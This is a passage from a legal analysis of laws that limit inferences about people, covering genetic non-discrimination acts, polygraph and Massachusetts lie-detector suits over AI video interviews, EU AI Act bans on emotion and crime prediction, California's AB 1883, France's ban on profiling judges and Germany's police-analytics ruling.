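GINA probably would not stop an employer from using software to look for genetic syndromes in an applicant's photograph. The software does not analyse DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites, so it does not perform a genetic test. Section 210 also excludes medical information about a disease that has manifested, even one with a genetic basis. The EEOC treats a disease as manifested if a suitably trained health professional could reasonably diagnose it, and it does not count a person's signs and symptoms, which include the facial features of a syndrome, as genetic information. The Americans with Disabilities Act might still help the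 applicant, since it restricts both medical examinations and tests that screen out disabled people.

If the software detects a condition too subtle for any doctor to see, Section 210 would no longer apply, because the condition has not manifested in the EEOC's sense. But the employer would still hold no "genetic information" as the Act defines it, because there would still be no genetic test and no sick relative.

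A photograph of the employee's daughter would probably lead to the opposite result. Disease in a relative counts as genetic information about the employee, and the definition does not specify how the employer must learn of it. The employer could argue that it had not requested, required or purchased anything, and the Act does not separately forbid inference. But the employer would still break the law if it acted on the inference.

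| What the employer learns | How it learns it | Genetic information under GINA? |
|---|---|---|
| An employee carries a BRCA1 variant | DNA test | Yes |
| An employee's DNA does not match a sample | DNA comparison | Yes, according to Lowe |
| An employee's mother had breast cancer | Question on a form | Yes |
| An employee has a syndrome that a doctor could diagnose | Software applied to the employee's photograph | Almost certainly not |
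| An employee has a variant with no signs a doctor could recognise | Software applied to the employee's photograph | Probably not |
| An employee's daughter has a syndrome | Software applied to the daughter's photograph | Probably yes |

Another gap in GINA is that Section 208 rules out disparate impact claims. Under other American employment laws, workers can often use these claims to challenge a neutral-looking practice that disproportionately harms a protected group. A hiring model might give lower video interview scores to people with a certain syndrome without labeling it. A rejected applicant would have to show that the employer acted because of genetic information, even if nobody at the company knew that the scores reflected the syndrome.

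### Canada and Australia

Canada's Genetic Non-Discrimination Act of 2017 covers many more businesses than GINA does, including life insurers. According to a court summary of *Reference re Genetic Non-Discrimination Act* (2020), the Act makes it a crime to require someone to take a genetic test, or reveal the results, to sign a contract or buy something. According to Mondaq's *Genetic Non-Discrimination Act Upheld by the Supreme Court*, it also forbids businesses to collect, use or disclose results without written consent, with penalties of up to $1 million and five years in prison.

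The Canadian Act defines a genetic test more narrowly. The test must analyse DNA, RNA or chromosomes for purposes such as predicting, diagnosing or monitoring disease. Atlas's comparison had no medical purpose, so it would probably fall outside this definition. Asking about family history isn't a genetic test, and neither is analysing a photograph.

The constitutional challenge concerned whether Parliament had the power to pass the Act, not whether a state should ban such inferences. Quebec's government argued that regulating contracts is not criminal law, and the province's Court of Appeal agreed in 2018. The federal Attorney General also argued against the Act, which Wagners' *Supreme Court of Canada protects novel harm* describes as a first in Canadian history, so a patients' coalition had to bring the appeal. In July 2020 the Supreme Court upheld the Act by five votes to four. Justice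 Karakatsanis, writing for three of the five majority judges, held that the Act falls within the criminal law because it combats genetic discrimination and protects health. Joly, Dalpé and colleagues, in *Erring in Law and in Fact*, contend that the majority made serious legal and scientific errors, and that only limited evidence supports the public's concern about genetic discrimination.

Australia's ban covers only life insurers. Parliament passed it on 1 April 2026 and it took effect on 8 October. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Protecting genetic information is no joke* (2026), insurers that solicit or use protected genetic information in underwriting commit a strict liability offence, so prosecutors need not prove intent. Progress Educational Trust's *Australia bans life insurance providers from using genetic data to restrict coverage* (2026) adds that insurers may not use the fact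 that customers or their relatives have had a test or been advised to have one. Doctors often suggest a test because a disease runs in the family, so insurers could otherwise use that fact to infer a family history. Insurers may still use diagnosed conditions and symptoms, so they may well be able to use facial signs of a syndrome.

Some evidence suggests that Australian insurers had been using genetic test results. According to Insurance News, a pension funds' association told a Senate inquiry about research from 2021 in which about 10% of people who disclosed results received worse terms or were refused. Some might have had a similar outcome anyway because of their family history or existing symptoms.

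### Adverse selection

Insurers object that these laws let customers know more about their own risk than the company that covers them. A man who learns he is likely to die young has good reason to buy a large life policy, which the insurer must sell at the ordinary price. Claims rise, so the insurer charges everyone more, and some healthier customers leave, which pushes the price up again. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers make a similar argument for sex-based pricing.

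How much this matters depends on three quantities. Let $q$ be the share of customers who know that they carry a harmful variant, $r$ their risk of a claim relative to everyone else's, and $k$ the amount of cover they buy relative to everyone else. If all customers pay the same rate, the break-even price of a unit of cover, relative to the price for non-carriers alone, is

$$\frac{(1-q) + qkr}{(1-q) + qk}$$

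Suppose 1% of customers know they are carriers, and each is five times as likely as other customers to die during the policy. If they buy the same amount of cover as everyone else, the price rises by 4%, solely because they are pooled with the others. If they buy four times as much, it rises by about 16%. If only 1 customer in 1,000 is a carrier, the rise is under 2% even when carriers buy four times as much, and few customers would leave over that.

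The clearest evidence that people buy more insurance after a bad genetic test result comes from long-term-care insurance. In 2005 Cathleen Zick and colleagues reported on 148 healthy people in a trial of genetic testing for Alzheimer's risk. Those who learned they carried a higher-risk variant were nearly six times as likely to change their long-term-care insurance as those who received no result, though the researchers found no significant difference for life, health or disability insurance. In 2010 Emily Oster and colleagues reported that people with the Huntington's variant were up to five times as likely as the general population to own long-term-care insurance.

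So the insurers' worry is well founded for diseases that lead to years of expensive care. One small trial suggests it is less justified for life insurance. Insurers that may still ask about family history can also learn much of the relevant information about a disease like Huntington's, because most people with the variant have an affected parent. If Joly and colleagues are right that genetic discrimination was uncommon, insurers were not relying heavily on test results, and a ban should cost them little for now. The cost could grow as testing becomes cheaper and predicts more diseases.

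Canada's consent rule may weaken its ban on genetic discrimination, because a customer with a favorable genetic test result can apparently give an insurer written permission to use it. If enough customers did so in return for a discount, insurers could start to assume that those who shared no results had unfavorable ones.

### Scoring British embryos abroad

British fertility clinics are not allowed to rank embryos by polygenic score, which adds up the small effects of many genetic variants to predict a trait such as height or intelligence. But data protection law entitles patients to the raw genetic data from their embryos. Femtech World reports that patients can send the data abroad for scoring, and that several American companies, including Herasight, now offer the service. Critics say the method is unproven.

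A patient who has the scores can ask the clinic to transfer embryo number one without giving a reason. Cristina Hickman, an embryologist who founded a London clinic, raised this problem with the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which regulates British clinics. In Progress Educational Trust's *UK couples sending embryo data to USA for PGT-P*, she doubts that a judge would back a clinic that insisted on transferring a different embryo.

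The Chinese brokers who sent blood to Hong Kong also moved the analysis to a place where it was lawful, but the authorities could look for their couriers and vials. British patients need only send a file, which they have a legal right to obtain. The regulator could try to stop clinics from releasing the data, but patients who want a second opinion on a serious inherited disease would then lose access to it too. It could also tell clinics to ask patients why they prefer a particular embryo, but patients could lie. The ban still prevents clinics from offering the scores, so patients have to arrange the scoring themselves with a foreign company.

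## Bans on reading honesty, emotion or group membership from the body

GINA probably doesn't stop an employer from using software to look for signs of a genetic syndrome in an applicant's photograph, because the software doesn't analyse DNA. Other laws do restrict what employers and governments may infer from a face, a voice or a pulse. The laws that have been tested the longest concern lie detectors, and lawyers have recently tried to apply one of them to AI.

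### The Employee Polygraph Protection Act

A polygraph records a person's pulse, breathing and sweating during questioning, and an examiner uses the recordings to judge whether the answers were honest. By a common estimate from the 1980s, Americans took about two million polygraph tests a year, mostly for private employers. Congress banned most of that testing in the *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988*.

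The US Employee Polygraph Protection Act defines a lie detector as a polygraph, voice stress analyser or similar device used to form "a diagnostic opinion regarding the honesty or dishonesty" of a person. The definition therefore depends on what the user wants to find out. A hospital monitor collects much the same data as a polygraph, but the Act does not cover it because nobody uses it to decide whether the patient is lying.

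An employer may not require, request or suggest a lie detector test. It also may not use the results, ask about them, or punish anyone for failing or refusing a test. Workers cannot sign these rights away, except when settling a lawsuit. The Labor Department's rules in the Code of Federal Regulations also forbid an employer to accept results from a test the police carried out. They even forbid placing an unconnected polygraph in an interrogation room to frighten someone into confessing, although the employer would infer nothing from the machine.

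The Act exempts federal, state and local government employers, and the federal government may also test some defence and intelligence contractors. Private employers have three narrower exemptions, which allow polygraphs but no other lie detectors:

- Security companies may test applicants who would guard places such as power plants, or valuables such as cash.
- Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to them, and current staff during an investigation.
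- Any employer investigating a theft or similar loss may ask an employee to take a test if the employee had access to the property and the employer has a reasonable suspicion, which it must explain in writing.

Even under these exemptions, the examiner may not ask about religion, politics, racial beliefs, sexual behaviour or unions. An employer that tests an employee suspected of theft needs additional evidence before it can act on the result, and the other exempt employers may not use the result as their only reason for acting against someone.

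The original Act set a maximum civil penalty of $10,000. Workers and applicants can also sue within three years to be reinstated, hired or paid lost wages. They are in a much better position to sue than Target's customers were, because people know when they are given a polygraph test.

The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 ended routine polygraph screening for most private jobs, though exactly how much testing fell is unclear. Employers could still try to assess honesty in other ways, because the federal rules exempt handwriting analysis and written and oral "honesty" tests from the ban, even if a machine scores the tests. In 1990 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reviewed the written tests and concluded that research had not clearly shown whether they could predict dishonesty at work. Employers could therefore still reject an applicant as dishonest on weak evidence from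 a questionnaire.

### Scored video interviews in Massachusetts

Massachusetts has a broader ban. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is AI Use in Massachusetts Illegal*, it covers any "device, mechanism, instrument or written examination" that an employer uses to detect deception, verify truthfulness or form an opinion about honesty. The law also requires a notice of the ban on every job application. Barclay Damon's *Massachusetts Employers Required to Provide Job Applicants Notice* puts the minimum damages at $500 per violation, plus three times any lost wages. According to Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024), nobody tried to enforce the notice rule for nearly 40 years, until two applicants sued retailers in April 2023.

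Brendan Baker applied to the pharmacy chain CVS for a supply-chain job in January 2021. CVS had him complete a video interview on HireVue, a platform that records applicants' answers and helps employers assess them. One of the questions was about integrity, according to New England Biz Law Update (2024). Baker did not get the job. His *Second Amended Complaint* alleges that the interview was a lie detector test and that he would have refused to take part if CVS had told him so.

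In February 2024 Judge Patti Saris refused CVS's request to dismiss the claim about the missing notice. According to ArentFox Schiff, she reasoned that the notice would have made Baker look at the interview more sceptically, even though it would not have identified it as a lie detector test. Bloomberg Law's *CVS Can’t Trim Worker Suit Over AI Use Under Lie Detector Law* (2024) reported that he could pursue all of his claims. But the judge did not decide whether the interview was a lie detector test. Mondaq's *Increase in Class Actions Alleging Violations of Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute* reports that the case settled that July, and JD Supra's *Compliance Check* reports that the terms were confidential.

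Dozens of class actions followed. In *Saint Cyr v. JPMorgan Chase*, an applicant alleged that HireVue's software analysed his language, tone and facial cues, produced an employability score and could evaluate integrity. In October 2025 Judge Brian Murphy dismissed the lie-detector claim. He held that the complaint showed only that interviews using the software "could constitute lie detector tests when used for that purpose", not that JPMorgan had used them that way. He sent the notice claim to state court.

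A purpose test keeps the ban from covering every tool that might reveal something about honesty, but it also makes the ban easier to avoid. Fisher Phillips advises employers to document what their AI tools are for and to avoid vendors that advertise "honesty scoring" or "deception detection". An employer could follow that advice and still receive a score that partly reflects whether the applicant seemed honest. The ban would still make such a product harder to sell, since the vendor could not openly advertise that it detects lies.

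The federal rules are stricter about voice stress analysis. They treat any system that uses it as a lie detector, even if nobody gives an opinion about honesty. A worker challenging such a system would need to prove how it works but not why the employer bought it. A video-interview product that analysed vocal stress might therefore violate the federal rule even if its maker called the result a communication score.

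### Three prohibitions in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also bans some inferences. Three of the prohibitions in Article 5, which has applied since 2 February 2025, cover conclusions about a person's emotions, group membership or future crimes. They bind both companies that supply an AI system for a prohibited purpose and organisations that use one.

The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the European Commission interprets the bans. The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say.

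| Provision | Forbidden inference | What the inference rests on | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(f) | A person's emotions, at work or in education | The article does not specify; the Commission says biometric data | Medical or safety reasons |
| Article 5(1)(g) | A person's race, sexual orientation, sex life, politics, union membership, or religious or philosophical beliefs | Biometric data, used to categorise individuals | Labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets; categorising biometric data in law enforcement |
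| Article 5(1)(d) | The risk that a person will commit a crime | Solely profiling, or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics | Supporting a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime |

The AI Act defines biometric data as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. It includes facial expressions, voice, gait and typing rhythm. Unlike the GDPR's definition, the AI Act's does not require that the data could confirm who the person is.

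**Emotions.** The Commission's 2021 proposal did not include this ban, as Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* notes. The guidance interprets emotions broadly and includes intentions, so an employer cannot avoid the ban by calling anger an "attitude". Software may record that a newsreader smiled but may not infer that she is happy. Pain and fatigue do not count as emotions, so a haulage company may use a camera to detect a tired driver.

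The workplace ban also covers recruitment and probation. A call centre may use voice analysis to track anger in its customers, but not in its staff. It may also use emotion recognition to train staff, as long as the results don't affect their jobs or reach anyone who assesses them.

The Commission interprets the medical and safety exceptions narrowly. It says an employer may not use emotion recognition to look for burnout or depression. Safety means protecting life and health, so preventing theft does not qualify. An employer might be able to monitor the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals, but could not use the results in a performance review.

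The guidance mentions lie detectors as one use of emotion recognition. An employer in the EU would probably break this ban by using AI to infer from an applicant's face or voice that she intended to deceive. She would need to show only that the system inferred her emotions or intentions, whereas an applicant in Massachusetts would need to show that the employer's purpose was to detect lies.

**Group membership.** According to the guidance, the second prohibition covers software that "claims to be capable" of inferring someone's religion from their face, so a regulator need not show that the software works. A social network also may not infer users' sexual orientation from their photographs to target advertisements. But the guidance excludes categorisation based on clothes, religious accessories or social media activity, so the ban would not cover the Facebook model that inferred sexual orientation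 from Likes.

The list omits health and disability, so this prohibition would not stop an employer from looking for a genetic syndrome in an applicant's face. The guidance also permits sorting people by skin or eye colour, which it distinguishes from inferring race. That distinction is useful in medicine, but a company that wanted to discriminate could often use skin colour as a proxy for race. The exception for labelling datasets has a clearer purpose, because a developer may need to know the race of people in photographs to check whether its software works equally well for everyone.

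Recital 42 in the AI Act's explanatory preamble says that people should be judged on what they have actually done. It says that characteristics such as nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car cannot be the sole basis for predicting that someone will commit a crime. One system the guidance considers likely to be illegal predicts which children will commit violent or property crimes, partly from the risk scores of their siblings and friends.

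The police may still use software to predict where burglaries will occur, as long as they do not then use a person's address to predict that person's crimes. Judges may use a risk tool when deciding whether to detain a defendant before trial, and prison authorities may use one when deciding on early release. The ban also does not cover predictions about companies or minor administrative offences. It generally does not cover a business that profiles customers to protect its own interests, unless the law gives the business a role in fighting crime.

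The word "solely" could let police evade the rule by adding one trivial fact to a profile. The Commission says any additional elements must be "real, substantial and meaningful". If courts agree, police will need some evidence of a person's past conduct before they can use software to predict that person's behaviour.

Violating any Article 5 prohibition can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Bureau of AI's *EU AI Act Fines*. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two figures (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small company with a turnover of €2 million would face a fine of at most €140,000, while a company with a turnover of €1 billion could face up to €70 million.

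There is little public enforcement so far. In September 2026, Denmark's digital agency announced that it had finished its first inspections for banned AI practices, which covered telemarketing among other industries (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026)). Telemarketers could break the emotion ban by analysing their staff's voices, but inspectors may also have checked them under the AI Act's separate ban on harmful manipulation.

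### Emotions inferred from typed text

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act refers to inferring "emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission still limits the ban to inferences from biometric data, because the Act defines an "emotion recognition system" that way. Other provisions use that term and Article 5(1)(f) does not, but the Commission argues that the rules should have a similar scope. Recital 44 gives this reading some support, since it discusses the dangers of inferring emotions from biometric data.

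An employer breaks the law if it uses AI to detect anger in a customer-service worker's voice on the phone. If it instead gives her typed replies to a language model and asks whether she is angry, the ban does not apply on the Commission's interpretation. Her manager may learn the same thing in both cases and hold it against her at her next review. The ban would apply if the software also inferred her mood from the rhythm of her typing, because the guidance treats keystrokes as biometric data.

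Transcripts are a harder case. An employer could convert an employee's calls to text and analyse only the words. This looks like the text analysis the Commission permits, but the text comes from processing the employee's voice, and the guidance does not cover such transcripts.

One practical argument for the Commission's limit is that, without it, the ban might cover a writing assistant that warns an employee that an email sounds hostile. But Parliament and the member states confined the ban to workplaces and schools because of the imbalance of power there, and that imbalance is the same when an employer analyses messages. The limit also matters more as language models improve, because many people write to colleagues and customers all day. The ban does not restrict employers who analyse these messages, though data protection and employment law may.

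American federal law has a similar gap. It bans voice stress analysis but allows machine-scored written tests of honesty. Massachusetts avoided that gap by including written examinations in its ban. The wording of the European article would allow the Court of Justice to close the European gap by rejecting the Commission's interpretation.

### California's AB 1883

California's new ban on inferring workers' emotions covers more than biometric data. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1883 on 30 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), prohibits employers from using an AI surveillance tool on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state". The act sets no start date, so under California's usual rule it will take effect on 1 January 2027.

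The statute is broader than the ban on predictions based on biometric data described in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. It defines a workplace surveillance tool as any system that collects, or helps to collect, employees' data, communications, biometrics or behaviour by means other than direct observation by a person. The definition would therefore cover a system that monitors the customer-service worker's chat messages and infers that she is angry, but not a supervisor who watches her and reaches the same conclusion.

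An employer might still argue that a separate language model is not a surveillance tool. For example, a manager might paste messages stored in the company's ordinary email system into a chatbot. The email system collects communications without inferring emotions, and the chatbot that infers them may not "collect" anything in the statute's sense. A prosecutor could respond that the two form a single system, and a court would have to decide.

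AB 1883 also bans employers from using AI surveillance tools to collect neural data, which it defines as information generated by measuring activity in an employee's nervous system. The ban covers collection, so an employer that recorded brain signals with such a tool would violate it even without inferring anything from them.

The statute is narrower than the European ban in that it refers to employees and does not expressly include job applicants, so a video interview like Baker's would probably fall outside it. It does cover public employers, which the federal polygraph law exempts. It has an exception for certain aircraft, defence and national security work where a federal law or contract makes the surveillance reasonably necessary.

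Its safety exception is less clear. An earlier version, described in a California Assembly committee analysis, allowed surveillance for safety only if the tool did not use AI to infer emotions. The final version omits that condition and states that the ban does not stop an employer from using a surveillance tool "to ensure safety". An employer could therefore argue that it may look for signs of anger in a forklift driver, but it is not obvious whether it could do the same with an office worker by claiming to prevent violence.

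Legislators removed much else as the bill progressed. CalMatters' *AB 1883* (2026) shows that earlier versions would have stopped employers from using surveillance tools to infer a worker's religion, disability, ancestry, veteran status or involvement in legally protected activity. Senate amendments also removed workers' right to sue, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*. The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors will enforce the law instead, so a worker who suspects that her employer is analysing her mood will have to persuade one of them to investigate. Penalties are capped at $500 per violation, so a company that monitored 1,000 employees would pay at most $500,000 if a court counted one violation for each.

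### Unreliable or intrusive

Supporters of these laws give two main reasons. One is that the inference is unreliable, so people lose jobs or liberty because of mistakes. The other is that the inference is intrusive, so an employer should not make it even if it is right. The California committee gave both reasons when it called the practices covered by the bill "particularly invasive and scientifically questionable". Recital 44 of the AI Act also cites the limited reliability of emotion recognition and its intrusion on people's rights. The Commission's guidance cites a 2019 review by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues, who concluded that facial movements are a poor guide to emotion because people express the same emotion in different ways.

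A law based only on unreliability should have different exceptions from one based on intrusion. The polygraph law's exception for theft investigations makes sense on grounds of reliability. Suppose a polygraph correctly classifies 90% of guilty people and 90% of innocent people. If 50 of 1,000 job applicants would steal, it flags 45 of them and 95 honest applicants, so only 32% of the people it flags are thieves. If the employer instead tests only employees it has good reason to suspect, and half of them are guilty, 90% of those flagged are guilty. The real accuracy of polygraphs is disputed, but for any given accuracy, a person the test flags is more likely to be guilty when the employer already has good evidence.

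That reasoning does not explain why the law lets security companies and drug distributors screen applicants with polygraphs, or why it exempts the government entirely. Polygraphs are no more accurate on people applying to guard a nuclear plant than on other applicants. Congress may have thought that the risk of hiring the wrong person justified both the errors and the intrusion, or it may have given in to employers with strong lobbies. The ban on questions about religion, politics and sex is easier to explain, since those questions would be intrusive even if the machine were perfectly accurate.

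The AI Act's emotion ban also fits the second reason better. The Act allows emotion recognition for medical and safety purposes, where a mistake could injure someone, which would be odd if inaccuracy were the only concern. It also allows a call centre to analyse its customers but not its employees, although the software is no more accurate on customers. That distinction makes sense if the concern is that employees cannot easily refuse or leave.

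Better instruments would gradually remove the first justification. If software could identify anger correctly across cultures and individuals, an employer could say that the ban had lost its factual basis, as South Korea's Constitutional Court said about the ban on revealing a foetus's sex. But the intrusion would be worse, because a worker who can hide her anger from an unreliable camera might fail to hide it from a reliable one.

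The strongest objection to a permanent ban is that an accurate tool could help people. Software that detected burnout early might let a company reduce a worker's hours before she became ill. If the reason for the ban is that the software is unreliable, a legislature should allow it once good studies show that it works. If the reason is that the software is intrusive, the employer should still not be able to run it on her, but she could use it herself and decide whether to tell her employer.

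People who accept the intrusion argument must explain why a supervisor may look at an employee's face and decide that she is unhappy. One answer is that a supervisor sees her occasionally and forgets most of it, while software can watch every employee all day and keep a record. That is a good reason to restrict continuous monitoring, but a weaker reason to restrict the analysis of a single interview.

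Neither justification fully explains the ban on predicting crime. Even if an accurate model showed that people with a particular nationality, address and family background were more likely to offend, most of them might never commit a crime. Recital 42's principle that people should be judged on their own behaviour would still count against detaining or investigating any of them on those facts alone. A more accurate model would produce fewer false alarms, but police who relied on it would still be treating someone as a suspect because of what other people had done.

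## Limits on analysing data already lawfully held

Police forces that try to predict crime usually work from records they already hold and were entitled to collect. A collection rule cannot stop them, or a company that downloads published court judgments, so a legislature or court that objects has to restrict the analysis itself. France has made one kind of analysis of public documents a crime. Germany's Constitutional Court has held that analysing police records can infringe people's rights even if the police obtained every record lawfully. American courts have discussed inference in cases about police searches, but American free-speech law is a serious obstacle to inference bans.

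### France's ban on profiling judges

A 2016 law requires French courts to publish their judgments online for free. In 2025 the justice minister asked a working group chaired by Daniel Ludet to review the system. Its *Rapport sur l'évolution de l'open data des décisions de justice* (2025) counted about 1.3 million judgments in the main database. The published versions hide the parties' names but normally show those of the judges and clerks.

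Judges' names in published French judgments let anyone work out how a particular judge tends to rule. An early website, SupraLegem, applied machine learning to these judgments, and an official review discussed the site before the 2019 reform. *Rapport Cadiet to Article 33*, a first-person account by pommedeterresautee, who worked on the site, reports that the review warned that statistics on individual judges would help litigants seek out a favourable judge and help campaigners target the others.

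Parliament kept the names public but restricted their use. Article 33 of France's 2019 justice reform bans reusing the identity data of judges, prosecutors or clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their "actual or supposed" professional practices. Offenders face up to five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, and French criminal law allows a fine five times as large for companies. The governing party proposed this wording in the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N° 1425*. The penalty is the same as for collecting personal data by fraudulent, unfair or unlawful means, from which the amendment took it, although anyone may lawfully collect a published judgment.

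The word "effect" means a prosecutor need not prove what a company intended, which was the difficulty for applicants suing over video interviews in Massachusetts. The word "supposed" extends the ban to false conclusions, so selling a worthless score of a judge's severity is the same offence as selling an accurate one.

But the ban applies only when identity data is reused, which leaves some ways around it. If one judge hears all the family cases in a small town, statistics about that court's family cases describe her without using her name. A lawyer who has appeared before her for twenty years can also tell a client from memory what to expect.

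A group of deputies challenged the ban before France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, arguing that better knowledge of how judges rule would make litigants more equal. The argument has some merit, since a large law firm can pool its lawyers' experience of a judge, while someone who goes to court only once has no such experience to draw on.

In decision 2019-778 DC, the Council upheld the ban. It reasoned that Parliament wanted to prevent profiling that could put pressure on judges or encourage litigants to choose their court strategically, either of which could impair the justice system. It found that the ban did not distinguish unfairly between litigants or upset the balance between the parties to a trial. The deputies had invoked freedom of expression against limits on obtaining copies of judgments, but not against this ban. The Council declared that the ban breached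 no other constitutional requirement, but did not discuss whether publishing a comparison of judges is protected speech.

### No prosecutions, and a proposal to hide the names

Ludet's working group heard evidence from more than 60 people and found no prosecutions under the ban. It found that legal publishers and legal-analytics firms avoid profiling judges. It still presumed the offence to be ineffective, because people profile judges in private, often starting with a search engine, and French prosecutors can do little about operators abroad. Both findings are plausible, since a company has to advertise the judge scores it sells, while a law firm can compile its own spreadsheet without telling anyone.

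The ban does not seem to have seriously harmed the industry. France's enterprise directorate told the working group that the country's legal-technology sector is among the most dynamic in Europe. Some publishers said they needed the parties' names for their analysis but could do without the judges'. In the United States, which does not restrict this kind of reuse, companies sell analyses of individual judges.

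Supporters of the ban doubt that the statistics reveal much about individual judges. The Union syndicale des magistrats (2025), France's largest judges' union, objects that figures can make a presiding judge look lenient or severe when they ignore the other judges on the panel, who change at almost every hearing. French panels also keep their votes secret, so an analyst cannot tell which judge wanted which result.

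Small samples add to the problem. Suppose a judge would allow 20% of appeals in the long run. Over $n$ appeals of similar difficulty, the share she actually allows will usually (95% of the time) fall within about

$$0.20 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.20 \times 0.80}{n}}$$

After 50 appeals, that range runs from 9% to 31%, so two judges with identical views could easily look very different. After 1,000 appeals, it runs from 17.5% to 22.5%. The sampling objection therefore gets weaker as France publishes more judgments, although differences between the cases that judges hear would remain. The union also fears that judges who know someone is scoring them will change their rulings to avoid criticism. Making the scores accurate would not answer this objection, because accurate scores would put at least as much pressure on judges as inaccurate ones.

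A smaller judges' union and several lawyers' unions want judges to stay identifiable, because judges rule in the name of the people and should answer for what they do. The ban makes it harder to hold judges accountable, since the public can see who decided a case but nobody may publish a comparison of that judge's record with a colleague's. The ban has no exception for research. A scholar testing whether the outcomes of asylum appeals depend on the judge would need the judges' names, and on a literal reading would commit a crime even by publishing the results without them.

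The Union syndicale des magistrats wants to go further and hide the names of all judges and clerks, partly for their safety. Ludet's working group agreed almost unanimously, and proposed offering publishers and researchers fuller versions under a paid licence. The group acknowledged that the safety argument is mainly precautionary. It identified only one confirmed case of open data leading directly to threats or a confrontation, in which holidaymakers demanded that a judge explain some rulings. The union also describes a parent confronting a judge at a school gate, but the press had named that judge.

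Article 10 of a government bill on criminal justice took up the proposal. According to franceinfo's *Le projet de loi sur la justice criminelle de Gérald Darmanin rejeté* (2026), a National Assembly committee rejected the whole bill in June 2026, so the full chamber debated the Senate's version. Later that month, the Assembly adopted two amendments deleting Article 10. K/Bidi, Castor and colleagues argued in *Amendement N° 26* (2026) that open judgments serve the general interest. Houlié argued in *Amendement N°6* (2026) that hiding the names would make judgments harder to understand and analyse. LCP's *Justice criminelle* (2026) reported that deputies would vote on the whole bill on 7 July.

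Article 10 would have added a data restriction to the inference ban. The restriction would have been easier to enforce than the ban, because a court can check whether a published file contains a name. It would also have stopped everyone from using the names for purposes the ban allows, such as finding out who decided a particular case.

### Germany's ruling on police databases

The German case concerned laws in the states of Hesse and Hamburg that let police link separate databases and search them together. Police in Hesse did this thousands of times a year on the hessenDATA platform, while Hamburg had not yet used its power. Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, the civil liberties group behind the complaint, gives its account of the case in *Police Act and Constitution Protection Act Hesse*.

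On 16 February 2023 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled against the Hesse and Hamburg laws on automated data analysis by the police. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) explains that such analysis interferes with the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over their personal data. The interference affects everyone whose data the police process, including people they do not suspect of anything.

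The first of the court's two reasons concerns purpose. Police who want to use data for a new purpose generally need grounds that would have justified collecting it for that purpose. A platform that mixes data from many investigations makes this rule hard to follow, because officers may lose track of why their colleagues collected each record.

The court's second reason was that analysis can do harm that the original collection did not, because it can produce new information about a person and come close to a full profile. Suppose the police hold a witness statement, a traffic report and a noise complaint that all mention the same man. Each record reveals little about him, but software that links them to each other and to his acquaintances might flag him as a likely gang member. Even if the police followed the rules on the purposes for which each record could be used, they would need a separate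 justification for that analysis.

The court made the permissible grounds for analysis depend on how intrusive the analysis could be, but did not prohibit any particular conclusion. To assess intrusiveness, it considered the type and amount of data, the method, the risk of error and discrimination, and how easily someone can trace how the software produced its results.

| What the law lets police do | When they may do it |
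|---|---|
| Use broad data and powerful methods that can reveal a great deal about people | To protect especially important interests, such as life or liberty, from a sufficiently identifiable danger |
| Carry out less intrusive analysis | To prevent at least considerable crimes where there is an identifiable danger; a weaker threshold may be enough if the interest is especially important |
| Learn no more than officers could realistically find out by hand, only faster, or identify dangerous places without producing personal information | Following the rules on purpose may be enough |

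The two state laws allowed unlimited data to be analysed by almost any method, including self-learning systems, without requiring an identifiable danger. Hamburg argued that its law covered only "data interpretation", a narrower activity than "data analysis", but the court found that this wording did not reliably limit the software. The states also could not rely on the limits of existing technology, because the court judged the laws by what they would permit if the technology improved, which matters a great deal for AI.

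Hamburg's provision became void immediately. Hesse could keep using its provision until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under strict conditions. Officers needed specific facts suggesting that someone had committed a particularly serious crime, and had to expect similar crimes that would endanger life, limb or the security of the state. They had to explain this in writing each time, which gave inspectors a record to check. They could not include data from phone taps, undercover officers or similarly intrusive surveillance in the analysis.

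In May 2023, Germany's data protection authorities urged police and intelligence services to respect the ruling, in DSK's *Verfassungsrechtliche Anforderungen bei automatisierter Datenanalyse durch Polizei und Nachrichtendienste beachten* (2023). Hesse passed a revised law in the middle of that year. On the day of the judgment, Bavaria's interior minister had promised a new legal basis for the state's own police analysis system, as Euro Security's *Herrmann* (2023) reports. Bavaria enacted one in 2024, and the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte challenged it in 2025. The ruling has led states to write more detailed laws, but it has not stopped police from adopting this kind of software.

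### Kyllo, Carpenter and whether an inference is a search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police usually need a warrant to search a home. In 1992 federal agents suspected that Danny Kyllo was growing marijuana in his house in Oregon. They pointed a thermal imager at the house from a car across the street and saw that one wall and part of the roof were unusually warm. They inferred that he was using high-intensity lamps. A judge then issued a search warrant based on the scan, tips and Kyllo's electricity bills, and the agents found more than 100 plants.

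In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that scanning a home with a thermal imager was a search. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that police search a home when they use technology to learn something about its interior that they could otherwise have learned only by entering, at least if the technology is not in general public use.

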